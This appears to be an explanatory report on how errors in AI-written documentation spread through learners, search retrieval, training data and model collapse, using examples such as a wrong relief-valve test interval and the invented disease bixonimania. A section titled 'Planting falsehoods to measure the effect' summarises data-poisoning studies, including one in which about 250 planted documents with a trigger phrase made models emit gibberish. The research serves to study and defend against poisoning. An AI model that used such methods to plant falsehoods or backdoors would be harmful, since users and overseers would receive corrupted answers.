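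This is compatible with the chatbot study. AI-written courses are mostly right, so their readers seldom get the repeated warnings that the fully wrong feedback gave. Prior knowledge had a narrower effect in the maths experiment, where it helped people recognise wrong feedback as inaccurate but did not significantly change how much they learned. The abstract's findings on usefulness are best left aside because they appear to conflict. The always-wrong group found its feedback more useful than the other groups did, yet usefulness reportedly fell as errors increased.

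In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary pupils heard right and wrong answers from a robot running ChatGPT. Most could tell the two apart, and those who could solve the problems did so more reliably. Training adults to check for errors may not make them reliable. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a finding by Waldock and colleagues that medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after specific training.

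Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior engineering students how they spot a hallucination. More than half of the usable comments described judging the answer itself, most often by whether it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. This works for obvious errors, such as birds and fish in a table of dogs and cats, but not for a wrong test interval that looks plausible. Only about a third of the comments mentioned checking another source, such as a textbook or lecture slides. Others described asking the same model again.

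Changing the chatbot's style helps somewhat. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic, though learners did not consult other sources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, the warnings didn't indicate which replies to doubt. Learners still adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

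### Why a correction leaves something behind

Learners may keep using a false statement after someone corrects it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Even people who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, though they did so less when the messages gave another cause for the fire.

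One explanation is that once readers are told the closet was empty, they have no cause for the fire, so they fall back on the paint and gas, which did explain it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many viewers relied on the confession when judging guilt, even when they had read a warning beforehand and believed it. This is a harder case for the theory than a late correction, because these viewers never had a reason to accept the video.

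The effect seems likely to be strong in courses. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of false information. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had met it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. An apprentice hears the wrong test interval from an instructor, studies it for the exam and may wait years for the correction. However, a test interval is simpler than the cause of a fire, and a correction can replace 36 directly with 12, leaving no gap.

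### Evidence that AI material helps

Some trials, however, find that students learn as much from AI as from people. In the British trial, pupils resolved the misconception behind a wrong answer 95.4% of the time with LearnLM and 94.9% with a human tutor, compared with 86.8% when they read prewritten hints. Pupils tutored by LearnLM also did better on the next topic. *StudentBench* found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school. But a human checked every LearnLM message, a safeguard that a published course or a chatbot on a phone lacks.

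The wider research on AI in education looks more favourable than it should. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college teacher in Indiana. Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, and all 39 on AI in education reported substantial benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them and found impossible statistics, hallucinated references and studies that had not measured learning. In one, nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI outscored students who had no sessions. The 14 papers had more than 3,000 citations. A teacher who cites one of them in a training course on AI may pass on a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

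AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review from November, is much stricter. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. The share is low partly because the collection includes descriptive studies and literature reviews, which don't test for cause and effect. But of the 201 trials and similar studies among the 868 newest papers, only 32 met the standard.

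Students tended to learn more when they used AI to explain material or guide practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI, and the AI group knew more immediately afterward and a week later. Their AI tools presumably made some mistakes, so the gain is evidence that material can be useful even when it contains errors.

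In a trial in Turkey, teachers used AI mainly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students lost motivation and confidence, and test scores fell among the students of teachers whose classes had previously done worse. Errors that those teachers missed could be one reason, but the trial does not establish the cause.

### From the course to the workplace

No published study appears to have followed a false statement from an AI-written course into workplace practice. *A Review of Generative AI in Computer Science Education* (Reihanian, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found a lack of long-term studies even on how AI errors affect students' later results. Walker and colleagues likewise found no evidence on whether learning gains last; follow-up tests typically came within a week or so.

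The chatbot experiment shows that errors can enter learners' answers within a single session, and the research on corrections suggests that some would remain. Neither shows whether those errors would reach a maintenance schedule. To find out, researchers would have to record which apprentices learned the wrong interval, then compare the schedules they wrote months later with those of apprentices who learned the right one. They would also have to know what else could have corrected the mistake, because a planner who remembers 36 months may still schedule the work every 12 if the maintenance software fills in the interval from the standard.

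## How later AI systems take in published errors through search and training

Once the wrong relief-valve interval is on a public web page, an AI system can take it in through retrieval or training. A system that uses retrieval can repeat the error within days, as soon as a search engine has indexed the page. Because the system reads the interval from the page, correcting the page can change the answer.

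A company takes months to collect and prepare text, train a model on it and release the model. The model stores any error it learns from that text in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) notes that updating a trained model is expensive. The error may therefore last until the company trains a replacement. If the company collects the page containing the error again, the replacement may learn the error too.

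### From a search result to an answer

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant how often to test the relief valve on an air compressor. A search engine ranks the pages in its index by how well they match the question, and often by signs of reputation such as links from other sites. The assistant then selects a few passages from the top-ranked pages and summarises them in its answer.

Each step can make a false page more or less likely to affect the answer. The contractor's manual may use the engineer's own words and so rank above the standard, which uses more formal ones and sits behind a paywall. But the manual may also have few links from other sites, which lowers its rank. During selection, three copies of the false line can fill three of five places and crowd out the one page with the right interval. The summary may then mention that the passages disagree, or it may repeat the majority's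 interval.

### An eye condition that researchers invented

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

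In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms suggested it.

The first blog post dates from 16 March and the first preprint from 26 April, so these answers came within about six weeks of the first post. That is probably too soon for training, so retrieval is more likely. But the published accounts don't separate the two routes, and Osmanovic Thunström mostly describes the experiment as one about training data. Some answers may have involved neither route, because the team asked some of its questions about bixonimania by name, and a model can accept an unfamiliar name in a question, just as the models in the customs test accepted a wrong version in the prompt. The answers to questions that only described symptoms are better evidence that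 the models drew on the published material, because a model is very unlikely to produce the name by chance.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A false page is more likely to affect the answer to a narrow question like this because few other pages match the question. Questions about one clause of one standard are often just as narrow.

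Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) also cited the invented condition, bixonimania, as real in a journal paper on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. The editor retracted the paper sixteen months later, in March 2026. According to the retraction notice (2026), the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and the authors disagreed.

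Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, since a reader or a ranking program would find blog posts, preprints and a peer-reviewed paper that seem to agree. But she doesn't describe comparing answers before and after the citation, and the accounts don't include the share of questions that produced a false answer. The April 2024 chatbots are also long out of date. After news of the experiment spread in April 2026, several chatbots began correcting their answers, probably because their searches found articles about the hoax.

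### Whether search systems favour AI-written text

AI-written pages would spread errors faster if search systems ranked them above pages written by people. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this with 1,000 questions and ten web pages from Google results for each. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining material from those pages. The team added the articles one at a time and tracked how many reached the top ten. In a separate run, they added articles in which the model had replaced correct facts with plausible wrong ones.

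They compared two ways of ranking pages. BM25, a long-established formula, scores each page by the words it shares with the question. The other method had GPT-5-nano judge the pages.

| Articles added | AI-written share of all pages | Ranked by | AI-written share of top ten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | BM25 | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | 0% | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary | 50% | BM25 | 68% | 69.1% |
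| Ordinary | 50% | GPT-5-nano | 76% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary | 67% | BM25 | 81% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary | 67% | GPT-5-nano | 80% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | 67% | BM25 | 19% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | 67% | GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 67.9% |

Ordinary AI-written articles made up a larger share of the search results than of the articles available, but the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. Yu and colleagues consider this a hidden danger because a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice that its sources had become almost entirely AI-written.

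However, the setup favoured the AI articles, because the prompt told the model to write as a specialist in search rankings and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages. The AI articles were also correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), so part of their success may be deserved.

The misleading articles ranked much lower, but this is only partly reassuring because the model wrote them without the original pages and changed facts throughout. A compressor manual with forty correct lines and one wrong interval is more like the ordinary articles, which ranked very well.

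Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers, the programs that find matching passages, on 14 collections of paired passages. The two passages in each pair had the same meaning, but a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on MS MARCO-style data, which pairs search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. All five favoured the AI version in every collection, though sometimes only slightly. The other eight, including several general-purpose embedding models, showed no consistent preference.

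Training on relevance labels seems to cause the preference for AI text. When Huang's team trained three of the neutral or human-leaning retrievers this way, all three shifted towards AI text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found the same shift in one of them, Contriever. On a collection of scientific claims, its score for the top result went from 20 points in favour of human text to 26 in favour of AI text.

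The two teams disagree about why some retrievers seem to favor AI text. Huang and colleagues point out that passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest of the collection, and that AI text is more predictable too. A retriever could therefore learn to treat predictable prose as a sign of relevance. But Huang's team found only a tiny correlation, at most 0.033 in magnitude, between predictability and a passage's score. Xion and Nejdl used the retrievers themselves to measure predictability and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. The cause remains unsettled. Neither team tested a live search engine, which would also use links, dates and users' clicks.

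An AI assistant can cite articles written by another company's model as sources. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's Grok model, nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The newspaper chose the questions, so its test doesn't measure how common such citations are.

### How much of the web AI has written

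Estimates of the AI-written share of the web depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of model prose. They make mistakes in both directions. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human pages, and flags 20% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%. Pages from before 2022 help to estimate the rate of wrong flags, because there was little AI text then and almost every flag must be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues used the same idea when they subtracted the earlier rate of unmatched references.

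*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

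That interval is probably too narrow. For 2019, when few websites used language models, the corrected estimates still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites are. A few percentage points of the current figure could likewise be error that the correction didn't remove.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors but got a much lower figure. It found signs of AI authorship in about 10% of English-language pages sampled in July 2026 (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Likely reasons for the gap are that Pew did not correct for AI text the detector missed, and that the two teams drew the line between human and AI pages differently. The restriction to English can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

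New text has a higher AI share than the web as a whole, which still contains decades of older pages.

| Estimate | Text examined | Date | AI-written or AI-edited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, many languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All pages, English | July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | More than a third |
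| Dolezal and colleagues, cited by Pew | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay | American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | About 9% |

Pew Research Center acknowledges that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, so its figure for newer pages may not hold for undated ones. The AI share of new text may also have stopped growing in places. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the marketing company Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026.

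AI text is spread unevenly across the web. It appeared on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which were mostly those of small businesses, local groups and individuals. Government and university sites had less of it than commercial sites. A search engine that ranks pages partly by links would therefore show less AI text than the overall average suggests, except for narrow questions answered only on obscure pages.

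None of these percentages measures falsehood. AI-written pages can be accurate, and the sites that used no AI in 2019 contained plenty of errors. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether factual accuracy fell as AI text increased and found no statistically significant evidence that it did. Their result makes a large, general decline less likely, but it provides little evidence about details such as clause numbers and test intervals, where a few wrong pages can dominate a topic without changing the average for the web.

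### What builders of training data remove

Common Crawl is also one of the main sources of text for training language models. Companies seldom publish their methods, but the builders of some open datasets do. Penedo and colleagues (2024) made one of the best known, FineWeb, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the main text of each page, dropped pages on blocked sites and pages not in English, removed text with signs of poor quality, such as many repeated lines, and then removed near-duplicates.

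None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Quality filters remove much of the web's spam, and some errors with it, but they select pages by how they are written. The compressor manual would pass easily because it is fluent, well organised and mostly correct. A filter trained to select educational text might even give it a high score.

Removing duplicate pages from training data limits the spread of some errors. In an invented example, 40 web pages give a test interval for a certain valve. Thirty give the wrong interval, 36 months, and ten give the correct one, 12 months. A well-calibrated model trained on all 40 would give the wrong interval a probability of about 75%. If 26 of the 30 wrong pages are copies of the same manual, removing duplicates leaves five wrong pages and ten correct ones, and the probability of the wrong interval falls to about 33%. A real model's probabilities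 don't match page counts this closely.

Removing duplicates does not catch a claim that people have reworded. A contractor's manual, a slide and a Japanese translation can all state the interval without sharing a sentence, so a program that compares wording keeps all three. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, because removing them across all 96 snapshots did not improve their models. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the training data many times.

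Models learn facts that appear often in their training data much better than facts that appear rarely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a large model, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The same should apply to false claims. A model is unlikely to recall an error that appears once on an obscure page, though it may still guess wrongly about the same fact. It is more likely to learn an error that has spread widely, especially if the correct version is rare.

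### A method that never existed

No laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, though the phrase sounds like one. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated accidents. The first happened when somebody digitised two-column papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in the left column to "electron microscopy" in the right.

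Decades later, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. It was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", the real technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The papers cannot have got the phrase from GPT-3, which did not exist until 2020.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in another paper in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher retracted that paper in 2024 for several reasons, including suspect peer review. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about one of them, Elsevier defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but the material in that paper came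 from bacteria grown on date syrup. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the nonsense phrase by asking them to continue extracts from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. Snoswell's team concluded that the models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, which was in GPT-3's training data but not in that of the two older models.

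The inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and could memorise far more of its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) is another reason not to treat a completion as proof of what the training data contained. The test also began with extracts from the 1950s papers, so the models may only have been reproducing text from a bad scan. It would be a more serious error for a model to recommend the technique to someone who asked how to photograph bacteria, but Snoswell and colleagues describe no test of that.

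It is also unclear how much the models contributed to the later papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with authors using AI. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested to Retraction Watch that a model had produced the phrase and that a network of dishonest authors had then copied it from paper to paper. Further translation errors would also make the phrase more common. The case is good evidence that an accidental error can enter several generations of models, but weaker evidence that those models put it back into the literature.

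Filtering the training data to remove every page that contains an erroneous phrase would be simple, but it would also remove the articles that explain why the phrase is wrong.

### Planting falsehoods to measure the effect

Researchers can measure the effect of training on false text more directly by planting it in the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a public text collection with AI-written medical misinformation and trained models from scratch on the result. Clinicians then judged whether the models' answers were harmful, without knowing which model had produced each one.

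In one test, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training text with vaccine misinformation. That is one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 2,000 short articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content from a model with 4 billion parameters rose by 4.8%. The articles probably had an effect because they made up a much larger share of the training text about vaccines than of the whole collection.

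The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a company that relied on those scores would not notice the poisoning. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions from across medicine, and few of the questions concern any one topic on which errors were planted. A model can also pick the right option from a list and still write something false when it answers in its own words.

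It is hard to know how this scales to today's models, which are far larger and trained on far more text. If the share of false text is what matters, an attacker would need many more articles. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents mattered more than the share. About 250 planted documents made models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But no ordinary document contained the trigger, so nothing in the clean text counteracted the planted documents. A false claim about an obscure valve may likewise have almost no true text to counteract it, unlike a false claim about vaccines, which a great many true ones contradict.

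Experiments with planted falsehoods, such as bixonimania, show what can happen when somebody deliberately writes consistent false text and puts it where a model will find it. Accidental errors are usually less consistent. One AI-drafted manual may give 36 months, another 24 and a third the correct 12, so the errors partly cancel out. These experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary documentation mistakes reach a model.

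### Fabricated citations in training data

Fabricated citations seem likely to enter training data, because published papers contain many thousands of them and Google Scholar lists some as if they were real works. Yet no published study appears to have shown a current model reproducing a fabricated citation because the citation was in its training data.

A study of whether a model learned a made-up citation in training would have to rule out two other explanations. The model might have found the citation through search, so researchers would need to switch search off. It might also have made up the same citation independently, as models from different companies have done with package names. This is more likely when the citation has a plausible title and common surnames.

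Finding the citation in the model's training data would help, but most companies keep that data secret. The most convincing test would be to train an open model twice, once on the full data and once without the documents that contain the citation, and then ask both versions for references on the topic. Alber and colleagues similarly compared poisoned and clean models for medical misinformation, at a scale a university team could afford.

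## Model collapse and the accuracy of later models

A model that learns the wrong relief-valve interval can write new pages containing it, and later models can learn from those pages. Researchers have studied loops like this since 2023 under the name model collapse. Most of their experiments measure how varied a model's output is and how well it predicts ordinary text. Neither measure shows whether the model's statements are true, although the press often presents the results as evidence that AI-written text will make later models less accurate.

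### Training on a predecessor's output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

Three kinds of error build up over generations of models. The main one is statistical error, which arises because any finite sample leaves out some rare cases by chance. A model may also be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two separate clusters. Finally, the training procedure may produce a poor fit even when a better one exists.

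Statistical error can remove a rare fact from the training data. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's statements gives a certain clause number, and its successor trains on a random sample of 10,000 of the model's statements. The chance that none of them contains the clause number is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, later models cannot recover the number unless someone adds outside data.

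For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, used it to generate new ones, and repeated the process. They tested each generation on real articles using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

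Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on model output then raised it, but it levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, according to *Position*, a critical review of collapse research by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025).

The paper's best-known example starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The ninth-generation model continued it with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. But the first model, which had trained only on real articles, had already described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". The output was fluent but wrong even before models began training on generated text, so the example shows a loss of coherence more than of accuracy.

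In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

### A worked example with a bell curve

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has only two parameters: a mean and a variance, which measures spread. Suppose a program draws n values from a curve with variance σ², fits a new curve to them, draws n values from the new curve, and repeats. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. On average it slightly underestimates the variance, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds,

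expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 values per round, the expected variance is 60.5% of the original after 50 rounds and 13.4% after 200.

Most runs lose more variance than this, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a fitting method that corrects the underestimate. With that method, the expected variance never falls, but the variance in almost every run still shrinks towards zero.

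| Rounds | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, typical run | Corrected method, average | Corrected method, typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 36% | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 100% | 13% |

The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs a little from the one before. Suppose real relief valves open at 10 bar on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. After 200 rounds of maximum likelihood, the fitted mean is typically off by about 0.47 bar, while the fitted standard deviation in a typical run is about 0.07 bar. In this simple case, collapse does produce a confident error, because the final curve would give almost no probability to pressures near the true average.

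*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the number of training rounds before a simple model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. A word that appeared 100 times would last about 100 times as long as one that appeared once.

Total collapse takes far longer, although an obscure clause number could still disappear in the first round. In a similar model, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of rounds before total collapse grows with the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For training data on the scale of the web, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

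### Replacing old data or adding to it

These calculations assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In practice, old pages stay online when new ones are added. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations by training two series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one series, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, while in the other they were added to it.

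The models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when new stories were added to the old ones. Larger datasets do not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether models preserve their first dataset, regardless of who wrote it.

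Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose slowly. The models kept major features but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Rare details can therefore disappear even when the overall error looks acceptable.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, N the number of examples added in each generation, σ² the variance of the random noise and g the generation. The test error is then

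with replacement: σ²d/(N − d − 1) × g

with accumulation: σ²d/(N − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs and 111 examples per generation, the first factor is 0.1σ², which gives these errors.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10σ² | 0.10σ² |
| 10 | 1.00σ² | 0.155σ² |
| 100 | 10.0σ² | 0.163σ² |

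The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fit a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that there are more examples than inputs, and that the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed. Each generation reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of examples, and the original data stay in the collection. Most importantly for documentation, the noise is random and independent in every generation, so it partly cancels out. When authors copy a false test interval from one manual to another, every copy is wrong in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out.

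Accumulation also does not correct existing errors. The 1 at the start of the sum is the error from the original data, and every later generation has all of it. If the original data were consistently wrong, all the later models would be wrong in the same way, and a test drawn from the same data would not detect it.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the result to a broader class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. It proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in these models even as the share of real data falls towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases outside that class in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a simple statistical model of language to show that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone. They also estimated how much synthetic data a mixture can contain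 before the model collapses.

Developers lack the resources to train on all the data that accumulates, so they train on a subset. Kazdan (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found that when each generation was trained on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance declined slowly rather than explosively, as it does when old data are discarded. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider training on such a subset the most realistic case, citing early documentation for Llama, GPT and Phi models that shows developers reusing old datasets and adding new ones.

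### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask a different question, whether a model keeps improving with more data if a fixed share of that data is synthetic, and reach a bleaker conclusion. In the regression models they study, as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop larger training sets from helping.

A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose someone estimates an average from a dataset in which one example in 1,000 comes from a faulty model, and that model's values are too high by one standard deviation. The estimate will be too high by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however large the dataset. This error is as large as the typical random error from a million real examples, so increasing the dataset from a million examples to a trillion would hardly help. The faulty examples therefore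 limit the estimate's accuracy, although the remaining error in this case is very small.

This result is compatible with the one from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay bounded over any number of generations and still be larger than it would have been without synthetic data.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some are based on rising error, others on lost variety, and one on whether extra data still helps. Two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

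Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the studies by how realistic they are, and predict that error will not rise catastrophically in future leading models. They expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are partly judging their own evidence.

The paper's eighth definition of model collapse, the appearance of "hallucinated data", sounds closest to false documentation. Hallucinated data is output that the original data would not have produced, whether or not it is true, so a model that repeats a wrong test interval from the original web pages does not meet this definition. The paper's concluding forecast does not cover hallucinated data.

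### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026) proves that exponential families, a class of relatively simple statistical models, always collapse when refitted by maximum likelihood to nothing but their own output. The class includes the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, and the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. In the paper's Poisson and Ising examples, adding a single outside observation in every round of refitting prevented collapse, even when the synthetic data vastly outnumbered that observation.

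King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a university press release, says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* also says that this worked every time. But the preprint says the outcome depends on the model and the outside data. The press release also says that building in prior knowledge prevents collapse, but in the preprint's Poisson example, a prior alone did not prevent it.

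A model that avoids collapse this way can still be inaccurate. In the paper's formula, the model's parameters never settle on one value. With one outside observation per round, they eventually vary about as much as an estimate from two real observations. If a type of compressor breaks down ten times a year on average, the model's estimate would be right on average but have a standard deviation of about 2.2 breakdowns, even if each round included a million synthetic records.

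The outside observation also has to be right, because the formula centres the model on the source of the outside data. A source that is consistently wrong would keep the model wrong. The press release suggests that the work could help prevent hallucinations from increasing, but the theorem concerns variety and does not account for accuracy.

None of the main mathematical results covers a large language model directly.

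| Source | Models covered by the theory | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Bell curves and simple lists of outcomes | Only the last model's output | Variety disappears |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Linear regression | All data so far | Error stays below 1.65 times its first value |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Regression, including a simplified version of neural networks | Real data with a share of synthetic data | More data can stop helping |
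| Jangjoo and colleagues | Exponential families | The last model's output plus one outside observation | Collapse can be avoided |

### How a falsehood persists without collapse

Models can preserve the variety of answers in their training data and still be inaccurate. In the invented case of 40 web pages, three-quarters give the wrong test interval. If a model is wrong 75% of the time and its successors train on data with the same proportions of right and wrong answers, they will also be wrong about 75% of the time. This is not model collapse, because both answers remain as common as before, but most users get the wrong interval.

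If each successor trains only on its predecessor's answers, chance variation eventually leaves a single answer. In the simple case that Jangjoo and colleagues analyse, the probability that an answer is the one that remains equals its starting share, so the wrong interval has a 75% chance of becoming the only answer. Over many such facts, average accuracy would stay at 25%, but the model would go from being sometimes right about each fact to being always right about a quarter of them and always wrong about the rest.

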